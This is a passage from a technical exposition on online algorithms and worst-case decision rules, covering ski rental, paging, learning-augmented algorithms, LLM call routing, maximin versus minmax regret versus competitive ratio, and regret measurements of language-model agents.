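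The amount of past data the agent has seen can also reverse the ranking. A fixed guess that is off by a minute beats an average of four trips but loses to an average of 36. The specification should therefore fix the amount of past data and, as the revised influenza figures show, supply the data in the form available at the time. The test period must also come after anyone last adjusted the agent or its rivals.

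How to interpret an agent's win depends on which rivals it was compared with. If the agent beats only the fixed rules, its advantage may come from using more data or from using data better. Adding a simple model updated weekly would help separate these explanations, and adding a model that gives old data less weight would test whether the agent is right to ignore old data.

Finally, the evaluator has to say how far the result should extend. Six months of deliveries cover about 130 mornings but only one town. If jams there come in runs, a rule that avoids the ring road after a jam will have an advantage across all 130 mornings. To support a claim about deliveries in general, the evaluator would have to sample many towns and report how the agent's advantage varies between them.

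## The competitive ratio, a guarantee against an unknown future

A test on a sample of towns is still reliable only if the towns an agent meets later resemble the sample. Sometimes there is no sample, or nobody knows whether the future will resemble the past. The competitive ratio is a standard for those cases, and it needs no probabilities because it holds for every possible future, including the least favourable one.

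It applies to online problems, in which an agent must make each choice before it sees later inputs. (The word has nothing to do with the internet.) Computer scientists compare the agent's result with the clairvoyant optimum, the best result obtainable by someone who knew the whole input in advance. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, gives the usual definition for problems where the aim is to keep a cost low. An algorithm A is c-competitive if there is a constant a such that, for every input σ,

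A(σ) ≤ c · OPT(σ) + a

where A(σ) is the algorithm's cost and OPT(σ) is the clairvoyant optimum. The competitive ratio is the smallest c for which this is true. The constant a covers start-up costs, which stop mattering once the input is long.

Vaze's textbook *Online Algorithms* argues that without assumptions about the future, it is hard even to define the best online algorithm. There is therefore no obvious alternative to comparing an agent with the clairvoyant optimum, though the comparison may look unfair because no real agent is clairvoyant. An agent that bets on one future may also do terribly in another. Keeping its cost within a modest factor of the clairvoyant optimum in every future protects it against such failures.

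### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $10. Each morning, a skier who hasn't bought skis must choose whether to rent or buy. A skier who knew in advance that the season would last x days would pay the smaller of x and 10 dollars.

Suppose the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth morning. If the season lasts nine days or fewer, this costs the same as the clairvoyant optimum. If it lasts longer, the skier spends 9 + 10 = $19, while the optimum is $10. The ratio is therefore never more than 1.9.

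No deterministic rule, meaning one that uses no randomness, can guarantee a lower ratio. Such a rule is defined by the day t on which the skier buys if the season is still going. An adversary who knows the rule can end the season that day, so the skier pays t − 1 in rent plus 10 for skis used for only one day.

| Buys on day | Skier pays | Clairvoyant pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $1 | 10 |
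| 5 | $14 | $5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | $19 | $10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | $24 | $10 | 2.4 |

The ratio is 1 + 9/t up to day 10, which falls as t grows, and (t + 9)/10 after that, which rises, so it is lowest when the skier buys on day 10. A skier who never buys has no guarantee, since the season could be arbitrarily long. For a general price b, the best ratio is 2 − 1/b, which approaches 2 as the price rises. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, call the strategy of buying on day b the break-even algorithm, and list renting cloud servers and buying parking permits among the problems with the same structure.

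The constant a has to be zero here. A skier who buys on any of the first ten days pays at most $9 more than the clairvoyant optimum, so with a = 9 all ten rules would be 1-competitive. All ten also have the same worst-case regret, measured as the difference from the clairvoyant optimum, of $9. Buying on the tenth day has the lowest worst-case ratio because an extra $9 is a smaller share of a $10 bill than of a $1 bill.

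### A random purchase day

The adversary's strategy depends on knowing when the skier will buy. Suppose the skier flips a fair coin and buys on the eighth day if it lands heads and on the tenth if it lands tails. A season of ten days or more then costs $17 or $19, an average of $18, and the ratio is at most 1.8 for any season.

The best random rule spreads the purchase over all ten days. The probability of buying is about 6% for the first day and rises by a ninth each day, to about 15% for the tenth. A one-day season then costs 0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1, or about $1.54 on average, against $1. The ratio is the same for every other length of season, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one length over another. For a general price it is

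1 / (1 − (1 − 1/b)^b)

which is about 1.54 when b is 10 and rises towards e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, as b grows. Randomising therefore lowers the limiting guarantee from 2 to 1.58, and no random rule can do better.

This guarantee concerns the average cost and assumes what Albers calls an oblivious adversary, who fixes the length of the season before the skier makes any random choice. An adversary who can watch the skier and end the season right after the purchase pushes the ratio back up to at least 1.9. A test environment that reacts to the agent's choices can do the same, so evaluators who quote a guarantee for a random rule have to state whether their environment reacts.

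### Ignorance of the future, not lack of computing power

The skier's problem needs almost no computation, but even a supercomputer couldn't guarantee a ratio below 1.9 without randomising or knowing the length of the season. The competitive ratio measures how much worse an algorithm can do because it doesn't know the future, and it doesn't limit how long the algorithm may compute before each choice. Resource rationality instead counts computation against the agent and takes the probabilities as given. A good competitive ratio therefore doesn't show that an agent can run the algorithm before its deadline.

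The approximation ratio also compares a result with an optimum, but there the algorithm sees the whole input and lacks only the time to find the best answer. Proving that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 of the maximum in Max-Cut therefore still depends on P ≠ NP, whereas the adversary argument is enough to prove that no deterministic skier can guarantee a ratio below 1.9. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not affect the skier result, and a proof that P = NP would not affect it either.

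The evaluator's computing power can still matter. Once a run is over, the evaluator knows the whole input and can try to work out what a clairvoyant would have achieved. This takes one comparison in the ski problem, but it is NP-hard for some other online problems, as Albers reports for rearranging a list so that people find items near the front. In such cases the evaluator needs upper and lower bounds on the clairvoyant's result, as with the travelling salesman.

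Test runs alone can't establish an agent's competitive ratio, because the ratio is a maximum over all inputs. If the worst of 500 runs has a ratio of 1.4, the agent's competitive ratio is at least 1.4 and may be far higher. Establishing an upper limit usually requires a proof about the algorithm, which nobody has for a language model. Ski rental is an exception if the agent is deterministic and sees only whether the season is still going. The evaluator can let one season run until the agent buys, and the purchase day determines the ratio.

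### Two cache rules with the same ratio

Looking for the worst case can expose a real flaw in a method. Suppose a firm has two vans on a long straight road, one at kilometre 0 and one at kilometre 100, and always sends the nearer van to the next customer. If customers at kilometre 1 and kilometre 0 order alternately, the first van shuttles between them. After 1,000 orders it has driven 1,000 km, while a dispatcher who knew the orders in advance would have moved the second van 99 km once and left both vans there. The ratio of these distances grows without limit as the orders continue, so always sending the nearer van has no competitive guarantee. Albers describes a method that does have one, with a ratio of at most 2k − 1 for k vans, wherever the customers are.

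But the ratio can also fail to separate a good algorithm from a worse one. The best-known case is paging, the problem of deciding what to keep in a computer's small fast memory, or cache. The cache holds k pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there, a page fault occurs, and the computer has to fetch the page from slow memory and evict another to make room. The aim is to have as few faults as possible. Two common rules are

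- **least recently used (LRU)**, which evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, and
- **first in, first out (FIFO)**, which evicts the page that has been in the cache longest.

Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proved in 1985 that both rules have a competitive ratio of k, and that no deterministic rule has a lower one. The lower bound follows from the case of a program that uses k + 1 pages. One page is always missing from the cache, and the adversary always requests it, so any deterministic rule faults on every request. A clairvoyant evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future, and faults at most once in every k requests.

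Unlike this adversary, real programs often return to the same few pages. Suppose a cache holds three pages and a program requests A B A C A D A E over and over. LRU never evicts A, so after the first request it faults only on the other pages, which make up half the requests. FIFO evicts A whenever A has been in the cache longest, however often the program uses it, so it also faults on every third request for A. In total, FIFO faults on two thirds of all requests.

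Albers reports that LRU does much better than FIFO in practice. In one experimental study, LRU had between 1 and 2 times as many faults as the clairvoyant optimum. Caches often hold hundreds or thousands of pages, and for a cache of 1,000 pages the guarantee allows 1,000 times as many faults as the optimum, so it doesn't help in choosing a rule.

*Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen, 2018) gives more examples of this kind. A rule that empties the whole cache whenever it runs out of room never has fewer faults than LRU and usually has more, yet its ratio is also k. Letting LRU see the next few requests helps a great deal in practice but leaves the ratio at k, because the adversary can fill the visible stretch with repeats of the same request. A variant called Retrospective LRU has a worse ratio than LRU, k + 1, but had slightly fewer faults in experiments.

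An evaluator who ranked cache rules by competitive ratio alone would therefore rate some rules as equal when one is better, and put others in the wrong order. Vaze calls the ratio an "unforgiving metric", because an algorithm that is close to the optimum on almost every input still gets a bad ratio if it does very badly on a few.

### Weaker adversaries

*Online-Bounded Analysis* (Boyar, Epstein and colleagues, 2016) attributes the trouble with the competitive ratio to an adversary that is too powerful, and sorts earlier fixes into four groups. The first compares online algorithms directly with each other instead of with a clairvoyant algorithm. The second gives the online algorithm more resources than the clairvoyant one, such as a larger cache. The third takes away the adversary's control over the exact input, and the fourth rules out some inputs.

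Relative worst-order analysis belongs to the first group. It compares how two algorithms perform when each is given its own worst ordering of the same requests. By this measure, LRU beats the rule that empties the whole cache but still ties with FIFO.

Ruling out inputs does separate LRU from FIFO. An access graph rules out inputs by letting a program move from one page only to its neighbours in the graph. Albers reports that LRU's ratio is never higher than FIFO's on any access graph, and that on some graphs FIFO's is much higher. This agrees with practice, but the evaluator now has to know something about how programs request pages, which the competitive ratio did not require when all inputs were allowed.

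Hiding the algorithm's random choices from the adversary can also lower the competitive ratio. With a cache of k pages, one randomized paging rule has, on average, at most 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) times as many faults as the clairvoyant optimum. For a cache of 1,000 pages, this bound is about 15 instead of 1,000.

The diffuse adversary is a more general idea that lies between averages and worst cases. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for the inputs from a set given to the algorithm, and the algorithm's score is the ratio of the two average costs under the worst distribution in that set. Suppose the delivery agent's only information is that the chance of a jam is between 10% and 25%. The ring road averages between 24 and 30 minutes and the town streets 32, so the ring road is better under every distribution in the set. An adversary who could choose each morning's traffic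 would make the ring road take 60 minutes every day. Like the delivery agent, evaluators often have some data but not enough to trust one exact figure.

### Restricting the clairvoyant

Boyar, Epstein and colleagues proposed online-bounded analysis, which weakens the reference score instead of the input. The clairvoyant algorithm still knows the future, but it must do at least as well as the online algorithm at every point. It therefore can't use that knowledge to fall behind early in order to finish ahead.

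Online-bounded analysis improves on some of the rankings that the competitive ratio gives. Suppose jobs arrive one at a time for two machines, one twice as fast as the other, and the aim is to finish all the work as early as possible. One rule puts each job on the machine that would finish it first, and the other uses only the fast machine. The first rule never does worse than the second and sometimes does better, but both have the same competitive ratio. Online-bounded analysis gives the first rule a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 1.5.

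The restriction has no effect for paging, because the clairvoyant's best strategy for the whole input is also best for the input up to any moment.

The restriction is too strict for ski rental. If a skier never buys, the clairvoyant can't buy either, because buying on any day would mean having spent more than the skier by that evening. Both pay x for a season of x days, so never buying gets a perfect ratio of 1, even if the season lasts a thousand days and the skis cost $10. Boyar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is more favorable to greedy choices, those that are cheapest at the moment. It is therefore a poor standard for problems where doing well requires spending more now to save later.

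### Thinning the input

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, November 2026) proposes a repair that tests whether a bad case depends on its exact size. The method keeps each item of an input with a fixed probability, the sampling rate, and evaluates both the algorithm and the clairvoyant on the items that remain. For ski rental, the paper uses a continuous version of the problem, in which sampling multiplies the length of the season by the sampling rate.

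Using a single sampling rate does not change the competitive ratio in the two problems Banerjee and colleagues analyse. If the adversary knows that the evaluator will halve the season, it can start with one twice as long. The researchers therefore apply two rates to the same original input and ask whether an algorithm can beat the classical ratio at one or both rates.

In ski rental, it can do so against any single season length, provided it knows how far apart the two rates are. If the adversary may instead draw the length from a distribution of its choice, some random rule always beats e/(e − 1) at one of the two rates by at least a fixed margin exactly when the smaller rate divided by the larger is below about 0.34. For rules that always buy by the break-even day, the threshold is only about 0.31, so buying later can help here, although it never helps in the classical problem.

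They also study a seller who receives offers one at a time, knows the probability distribution of each, and must accept or reject it on the spot. The classical result guarantees the seller, on average, half of what someone who could foresee every offer would get, a ratio of 2. No set of offers reaches that ratio at two different rates, but the proven improvement is small. If one rate is half the other, the ratio at one of them is at most 1.95.

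In paging, by contrast, thinning can leave an input equally hard at every rate. A standard hard input for random rules requests one of k + 1 pages at random each time, and thinning it produces another input of the same kind. Every rule with a full cache also has the same chance of a fault on each request, so an evaluator can't use this input to separate LRU from FIFO, however much they thin it.

Thinning may be more useful as a check on a benchmark. If an agent does badly on a long list of tasks but well on random halves of it, its failure may depend on the exact length or arrangement of the list. A bad result that persists at several thinning rates is better evidence of a general weakness.

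### A forecast that may be wrong

A skier usually has some idea of how long the season will last. Research on algorithms with predictions studies how to use such a forecast without losing the worst-case guarantee. Trusting the forecast completely loses that guarantee. Suppose the skier buys at once if the forecast is ten days or more, and otherwise rents throughout. If the forecast is correct, the cost equals the clairvoyant optimum. But if the forecast is five days and the season lasts a hundred, the skier pays $100 instead of $10, and the excess grows without limit as the season gets longer.

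Kumar and colleagues use the forecast to move the purchase day instead. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast.

1. If the forecast is b days or more, buy on day λb.
2. If it is less than b days, buy on day b/λ, provided the season lasts that long.

Both days are rounded up to a whole number. With λ = 0.5 and a price of $10, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 20 if it is for a short one.

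| Forecast | Season | Skier pays | Clairvoyant pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 10 days or more | $14 | $10 | 1.4 |
| 10 days or more | ends on day 5 | $14 | $5 | 2.8 |
| under 10 days | under 10 days | rent only | the same | 1 |
| under 10 days | 20 days or more | $29 | $10 | 2.9 |

In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right, a bound called the rule's consistency, and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong the forecast is, a bound called its robustness. For λ = 0.5 these bounds are 1.5 and 3. The break-even rule, which ignores the forecast, guarantees a ratio of at most 1.9. A skier who uses the forecast with λ = 0.5 therefore accepts a worst-case bound of 3 instead of 1.9 in return for a bound of 1.5 when the forecast is right.

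*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that no deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off when the price is high. Suppose skis cost $1,000 and the forecast is for a very long season. To stay within 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast is right, the skier must buy by day 501, because the rent paid before the purchase can't exceed $500. The adversary ends the season on the day of purchase. Even if the skier waits until day 501, the total is $1,500, when renting all season would have cost $501, a ratio of 2.99. This argument, like the one for 1.9, needs no assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

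The theorem doesn't determine which λ to choose. With λ = 0.1 the two bounds are 1.1 and 11, which is attractive only to someone confident in the forecast. The skier has to choose λ before finding out how good the forecast is, so the choice still requires some judgment about the likely future. The guarantee limits how much a mistake in that judgment can cost.

A forecast can give probabilities for several season lengths instead of a single number. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example where skis cost $3 and the season lasts one day with probability 80% and five days with probability 20%. The average season is 1.8 days, and a skier who relied only on this average would never buy and would pay $1.80 on average. Buying on day 2 costs an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = $1.60. Kim and Fan's rule finds the best day to buy for the forecast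 probabilities, then moves it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. The rule can therefore use the forecast to lower the skier's average cost, while its competitive ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/λ − 1/b even if the forecast is badly wrong.

The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises two cautions that apply to AI agents that make their own forecasts. First, guarantees of this kind usually leave out the cost of producing the forecast. If the forecast in the example above cost as much as three days' rent, the ratio after a correct long forecast would be 1.7 instead of 1.4. Second, a forecast written as free text, such as a language model's remark that the season "looks fairly long", comes with no guarantee until someone turns it into the kind of input the algorithm expects, defines what counts as an error, and proves a theorem for that setting.

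### Routing work among language models

Calling a language model repeatedly is an online problem, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a task will need. *OR for AI That Does OR* (Bu, Tang and Zhang, October 2026) gives a guarantee for one version of this problem. Its system, OSCAR, uses language models to turn business problems, such as planning delivery routes, into mathematical models that a solver can handle. A separate program checks whether each new attempt improves on the best so far. OSCAR has to decide which language models to call, in what order, and when to stop.

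Bu and colleagues treat the search for the next improvement as a separate problem. Each call has a known price, and finding an improvement is worth G dollars. The system isn't told how difficult the improvement is, or whether one is possible at all. Its expected loss is its average spending on calls plus G times the probability that it stops without an improvement.

Their policy, the Escalator, starts with cheap models and moves to more expensive ones, never going back. It doubles its budget at each stage, like the program for an unknown deadline that ran its procedures for one second, then two, then four. They prove that its expected loss is less than 5.2κ times that of a clairvoyant, whatever the difficulty.

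κ is at least 1 and depends on how much the models' relative strengths change with task difficulty. It equals 1 if, for example, one call to the more expensive of two models always has the same chance of success as two calls to the cheaper one. If one call to the more expensive model matches two calls to the cheaper one on easy tasks but eight on hard tasks, κ is 2 and the guaranteed factor is 10.4, or 8 by a tighter version of the bound.

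The clairvoyant in this theorem knows less than the one in ski rental. It knows how difficult the task is, but not which calls will succeed. Suppose there is only one model, each call costs 2 cents, and G is $1. On an easy task, where half of all calls succeed, the clairvoyant keeps calling and spends 4 cents on average. The guarantee limits the Escalator's loss to about 21 cents. On a hard task, where one call in twenty succeeds, the clairvoyant spends 40 cents on average, and the guarantee allows a loss of $2.08. An agent that gave up without making a call would lose only $1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the clairvoyant's loss is less than about a fifth of G.

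To compute the theorem's schedule, the system must also know the price of each call and every model's chance of success at each level of difficulty, though the guarantee doesn't require knowing how likely each level is. The proof assumes that the difficulty stays fixed during the search, that calls succeed or fail independently at a given difficulty, and that failed attempts contribute nothing. The last two assumptions are doubtful for language models, which may repeat the same misreading or build on an earlier draft. OSCAR often revises its latest failed attempt.

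Bu and colleagues also tested OSCAR on five problems with two small models, which solved 29% and 48% of them on average in a single attempt. OSCAR reached between 95% and 100%. Two coding agents running much stronger models, Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code with Fable 5.1, cost 3.1 and 5.8 times as much per run as OSCAR. But the researchers set the number of attempts by hand instead of computing it from prices and success rates, so the proven competitive ratio doesn't apply to these runs, even though OSCAR still went from cheap to expensive.

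## What worst-case rules assume about rational choice

An agent can use the competitive ratio to make choices, as well as to evaluate algorithms, by taking the option whose worst ratio is lowest. Decision theorists have studied two similar rules since the mid-twentieth century, one from the statistician Abraham Wald and one from Savage. None of the three rules uses probabilities, but each makes assumptions about what a rational agent should care about.

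### Three rules and three different choices

Suppose an agent must choose between options a, b and c without knowing which of two states the world is in.

- **Maximin**, Wald's rule, selects the option whose lowest payoff is highest.
- **Minmax regret**, Savage's rule, starts from the best payoff available in each state and subtracts the option's own payoff. The difference is the option's regret in that state. The rule selects the option whose highest regret is lowest.
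- **The competitive-ratio rule** divides the best payoff available in each state by the option's own payoff, and selects the option whose highest ratio is lowest.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest payoff | Highest regret | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 12 | **12** | 88 | 8.3 |
| b | 100 | 2 | 2 | **10** | 6 |
| c | 40 | 6 | 6 | 60 | **2.5** |

Maximin selects a, minmax regret selects b, and the ratio rule selects c.

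If 100 is added to every payoff, maximin still selects a, because all the lowest payoffs rise by the same amount, and minmax regret still selects b, because the differences stay the same. But the highest ratio is now 1.10 for b and 1.43 for c, so the ratio rule switches to b. The ratio rule therefore makes sense only if zero has a real meaning, as it does for minutes of driving or dollars spent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no such zero, since adding a constant to all of them describes the same preferences. The ratio doesn't depend on the unit, however, which Terlizzese's *Relative Minimax* counts in its favour. Converting dollars to cents turns a regret of 10 into 1,000 but leaves a ratio of 2.5 unchanged.

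The result is different when a bonus arrives in only one state. If every option pays 20 more in state 2, maximin switches from a to c and the ratio rule from c to b, even though the agent gets the bonus whichever option it chooses. Minmax regret still selects b. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) lists immunity to such bonuses among the conditions that the mathematician John Milnor proposed for rational choice.

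Minmax regret has its own weakness, because adding an option it does not select can change its choice. Suppose the original table gains an option d that yields 1 in state 1 and 110 in state 2. None of the rules selects d, but it raises the best payoff available in state 2, so minmax regret and the ratio rule both switch to a, which maximin already selected. Similarly, in a benchmark that scores agents by their shortfall from the best known result, adding one specialised solver to the reference set can reverse the ranking of two agents, even if neither could have used that solver.

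### One pattern of behaviour, three explanations

So far the payoffs have been given. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, start instead from the agent's behaviour and ask which rules could have produced it. The agent's policy ranks its options for every set of states it might consider possible, whether one state or several. A rule can represent the policy if applying it to some table of values produces all those rankings.

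They proved that, when the rankings contain no ties, the three rules can represent exactly the same policies. For example, maximin applied to the table above ranks the options b, c, a in state 1, and a, c, b both in state 2 and when either state is possible. The other rules give the same three rankings from different values:

| Option | Values for maximin | Values for minmax regret | Values for the ratio rule |
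|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12, 12 | 3, 5 | 8, 32 |
| b | 100, 2 | 5, 1 | 32, 2 |
| c | 40, 6 | 4, 2 | 16, 4 |

One can build the new values in three steps.

1. When maximin compares two options, the loser is the one with the lowest value anywhere in the two rows. The best option in a state never has that lowest value there, so we can raise its value to a common maximum without changing any ranking.
2. Only the order of the values matters to maximin, so we can replace them with small whole numbers. With 5 as the maximum, an option's regret is its distance below 5, and the option with the lowest value has the highest regret. Minmax regret then agrees with maximin.
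3. Replace each value v with 2 to the power v. Differences turn into ratios, so the ratio rule agrees too.

An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't tell which of the three rules it follows. But a benchmark's designers fix the payoffs in advance, and the rules can then lead to different choices, as they did with a, b and c.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that a policy without ties fits these rules exactly when it satisfies closure under unions and closure under chains. Anyone who thinks a rational agent may violate either condition has a reason to reject all three rules as general accounts of rationality.

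### Swiss chocolate and overlapping possibilities

Closure under unions means that if an agent prefers x to y when the possible states are V, and also when they are W, it must prefer x to y when the possible states are all those in V or W.

This is hard to dispute when V and W have no states in common. If you would take an umbrella if you knew it was Monday or Tuesday, and would also take one if you knew it was Wednesday or Thursday, then you should take one when you know only that it is one of those four days. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice, as long as nothing else about your information changes.

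The condition is harder to accept when the sets overlap. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. He would eat it if he knew only that it was Swiss or American, or only that it was Swiss or French. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it if it might be Swiss, French or American. If he would take the risk with each other country separately, he must eat the bar however many countries are added to the list.

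Suppose Swiss chocolate is worth 3 points to Alex, any other chocolate is worth −1, and every country on the list is equally likely. With two countries, eating the bar is worth 1 point on average, so he should eat it. With six countries, it is worth −1/3, so he shouldn't. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore violates the condition, and seems right to do so, because each country added to the list makes it less likely that the bar is Swiss.

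### Skiing in the rain

Closure under chains requires a person's comparisons between bad outcomes to form a consistent order. Suppose that she prefers skiing to walking when it snows, prefers walking to skiing when it rains, and would walk if it might do either. Brafman and Tennenholtz take this to mean, roughly, that she dislikes skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. If she also dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, she must rank it below walking in the snow too. So if it might be warm or snowing, she must prefer walking to jogging, provided that she prefers walking in warm weather and jogging in snow.

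This sounds like ordinary consistency, but it can conflict with expected utility. Suppose she gets these points from each activity:

| Activity | Snow | Rain | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Skiing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jogging | 10 | 1 | 0 |

If the possible kinds of weather are equally likely, walking has a higher average than skiing in snow or rain (1 against 0.5), and skiing has a higher average than jogging in rain or warmth (1 against 0.5). Closure under chains then requires her to prefer walking to jogging in snow or warmth, even though jogging averages 5 there and walking 0.5. She must give up jogging in the snow, which she loves, to avoid a slightly worse outcome in warm weather. Brafman and Tennenholtz trace the rules' emphasis on the worst case to this condition.

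### Why likelihood drops out

Closure under unions also involves an implicit assumption about probability. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that, under mild technical conditions, it is equivalent to the combination of closure under unions of non-overlapping sets and a property called column duplication. This property says that an agent's preferences don't change if we add any number of states with the same payoffs as one already listed.

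For example, the delivery agent can choose the ring road, which takes 20 minutes without a jam and 60 with one, or the town streets, which always take 32.

| Route | Longest time | Highest regret | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 60 min | 28 min | 1.88 |
| Town streets | 32 min | 12 min | 1.6 |

Under all three rules, the van takes the town streets, even though the ring road is four minutes faster on average when jams come one morning in five. It would take the same route if jams came one morning in a thousand. Listing the 999 clear mornings as separate states wouldn't change the route, because they all have the same payoffs.

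Column duplication requires that splitting a state make no difference to the agent's choice. The argument for it is that an agent that knows nothing about the probabilities shouldn't change its route because of the wording of a list. An agent that follows the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every listed state the same probability, can do exactly that. If the list contains "jam" and "no jam", the ring road averages 40 minutes and the agent takes the town streets. If someone splits "no jam" into sunny, cloudy, rainy and foggy mornings, the average falls to 28 and the agent switches to the ring road. Maskin therefore regards column duplication as the condition that best captures complete ignorance.

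But complete ignorance is rare. An evaluator who has a year of traffic records and still scores the agent by its worst morning is ignoring those records. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a partial remedy, which is to apply maximin only to the states the agent considers plausible. An agent that considers jams implausible would take the ring road. However, someone still has to decide whether jams that occur one morning in five are plausible enough to count.

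In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) compare an option that yields 1 in each of a hundred states with one that yields 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. Maximin selects the first option. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that this choice is absurd only if the numbers are something like dollars. If the numbers are values inferred from the choices of an agent that uses maximin, they already reflect the agent's aversion to the last state. This argument works for describing an agent's behaviour, but it does not help with a benchmark whose points have a fixed meaning.

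Ran El-Yaniv studied the ratio rule by taking the payoffs as given and asking what conditions a rule should satisfy. His paper *Is It Rational to Be Competitive?* characterises the competitive ratio by a set of axioms and compares it with other rules for what he calls strict uncertainty. His textbook with Allan Borodin applies five such rules to a single leasing problem, including the principle of insufficient reason and a weighted mixture of the best and worst cases as well as the worst-case rules.

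### Opponents with interests of their own

A worst-case guarantee assumes that the environment will do whatever makes the agent perform worst. When the environment consists of other agents, this is often too pessimistic, because they have their own goals. Tennenholtz's *Rational Competitive Analysis* proposes excluding only their dominated strategies, which would be foolish to play under any theory of rational choice. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The agent then minimises its maximum regret against the strategies that remain, without assuming probabilities or an equilibrium.

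Suppose two agents bid whole dollars for an item, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Our agent values the item at $80 and knows that its rival values it at $20. If the rival might bid anything, our agent minimizes its worst-case regret by bidding about half its valuation. With a bid of $40, its regret is at most $39, which occurs if the rival bids nothing and $1 would have won. But for the rival, bidding $19 dominates bidding nothing and bidding $20 or more. If our agent rules those bids out, it can bid $20 and be certain to win. Its highest regret is then $18, when the rival bids $1 and $2 would have been enough.

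Tennenholtz's general formula gives a regret of $9 for this case, which is too low. That figure comes from a bid of about $10, which would lose to a rival's $19 bid and give up a profit of $60. Excluding dominated bids still cuts the highest regret by more than half.

Excluding dominated strategies helps much less when agents meet repeatedly. A move that looks foolish in one round can be sensible if it might lead the opponent to cooperate later, so few moves are dominated. Tennenholtz proves that in a class of repeated games where each player's best payoff is at least twice its second best, assuming that others are rational changes the agent's strategy only in the last round. An evaluator who runs agents against each other for hundreds of rounds therefore gains little from excluding dominated strategies.

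### Regret over many choices

Repeated choices also allow a weaker comparison than the clairvoyant optimum. Let ℓₜ(a) be the loss from action a in round t, and aₜ the action the agent took. Its cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a)

where both sums run over all T rounds. The second term is the loss of the best fixed action, meaning the single action that would have done best if the agent had repeated it in every round. Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. For instance, a regret of 50 after 100 rounds and 500 after 10,000 is 0.5 per round falling to 0.05. Like the criterion for boundedly rational inductive agents, sublinear regret constrains only the long run.

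Suppose 20 of 100 mornings have a jam. Always taking the ring road takes 2,800 minutes, and always taking the town streets takes 3,200. A clairvoyant, who switches roads whenever there is a jam, needs only 2,240. An agent that takes 2,850 minutes has a regret of 50 relative to always taking the ring road, but it is 610 minutes slower than the clairvoyant. Regret can also be negative. When jams come in runs, avoiding the ring road after a jam takes about 2,560 minutes, less than always taking either road.

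Because the comparison is weaker, an agent can achieve sublinear regret without any probabilities, though not by always choosing the action with the best record so far. Suppose two actions lose 5 and 0 in the first round, and in every later round the one with the better record loses 10 while the other loses nothing. An agent that chooses by record loses 10 in each of those later rounds. The two actions take turns losing, so each loses only about 5 per round on average, and the agent's regret grows by about 5 per round.

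Randomising solves the problem. An algorithm called Hedge gives each action a weight, reduces it after every loss, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. With d actions, losses between 0 and 1, and a suitable rate of reduction, its expected regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln(d)/2) for any sequence of losses. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

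### Regret in language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of its time on problems of this kind. After each round, the model was given the losses of all the actions and output the probabilities for its next choice. The prompts didn't tell it to minimise regret. Across random losses, losses that followed a trend, and repeated games, regret seemed to grow sublinearly in most cases.

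A finite run can't prove that regret grows sublinearly, so Park and colleagues fitted a curve in which regret grows as a power of the number of rounds. An exponent below 1 suggests sublinear growth. With random losses over 500 rounds, the exponent was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a standard algorithm with a proven guarantee. Going from 100 rounds to 500 would then multiply GPT-4o's regret by 3.9 and the algorithm's by 2.6. In these long runs, GPT-4o was given only the running total of losses for each action.

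GPT-4 handled the alternating losses in the example above because it noticed the pattern and predicted the next loss. Park and colleagues then ran two harder tests. One added noise to a similar pattern, and the other used an adversary that gave a loss of 10 to whichever action the model was more likely to choose. In both tests, the researchers could no longer rule out linear regret. A model that is good at spotting patterns may do well on a textbook worst case without having any worst-case guarantee.

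More recent tests mostly use bandit problems, in which the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B had more regret in a group with access to other agents' experience than alone, and the groups quickly settled on a narrower set of actions. Access to the group made no clear difference for Qwen and Ministral models. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) compares methods built on language models with LinUCB, an algorithm that assumes rewards depend linearly on known features. LinUCB's regret grew linearly in an environment where this assumption was false, while the regret of the language-model methods grew sublinearly.

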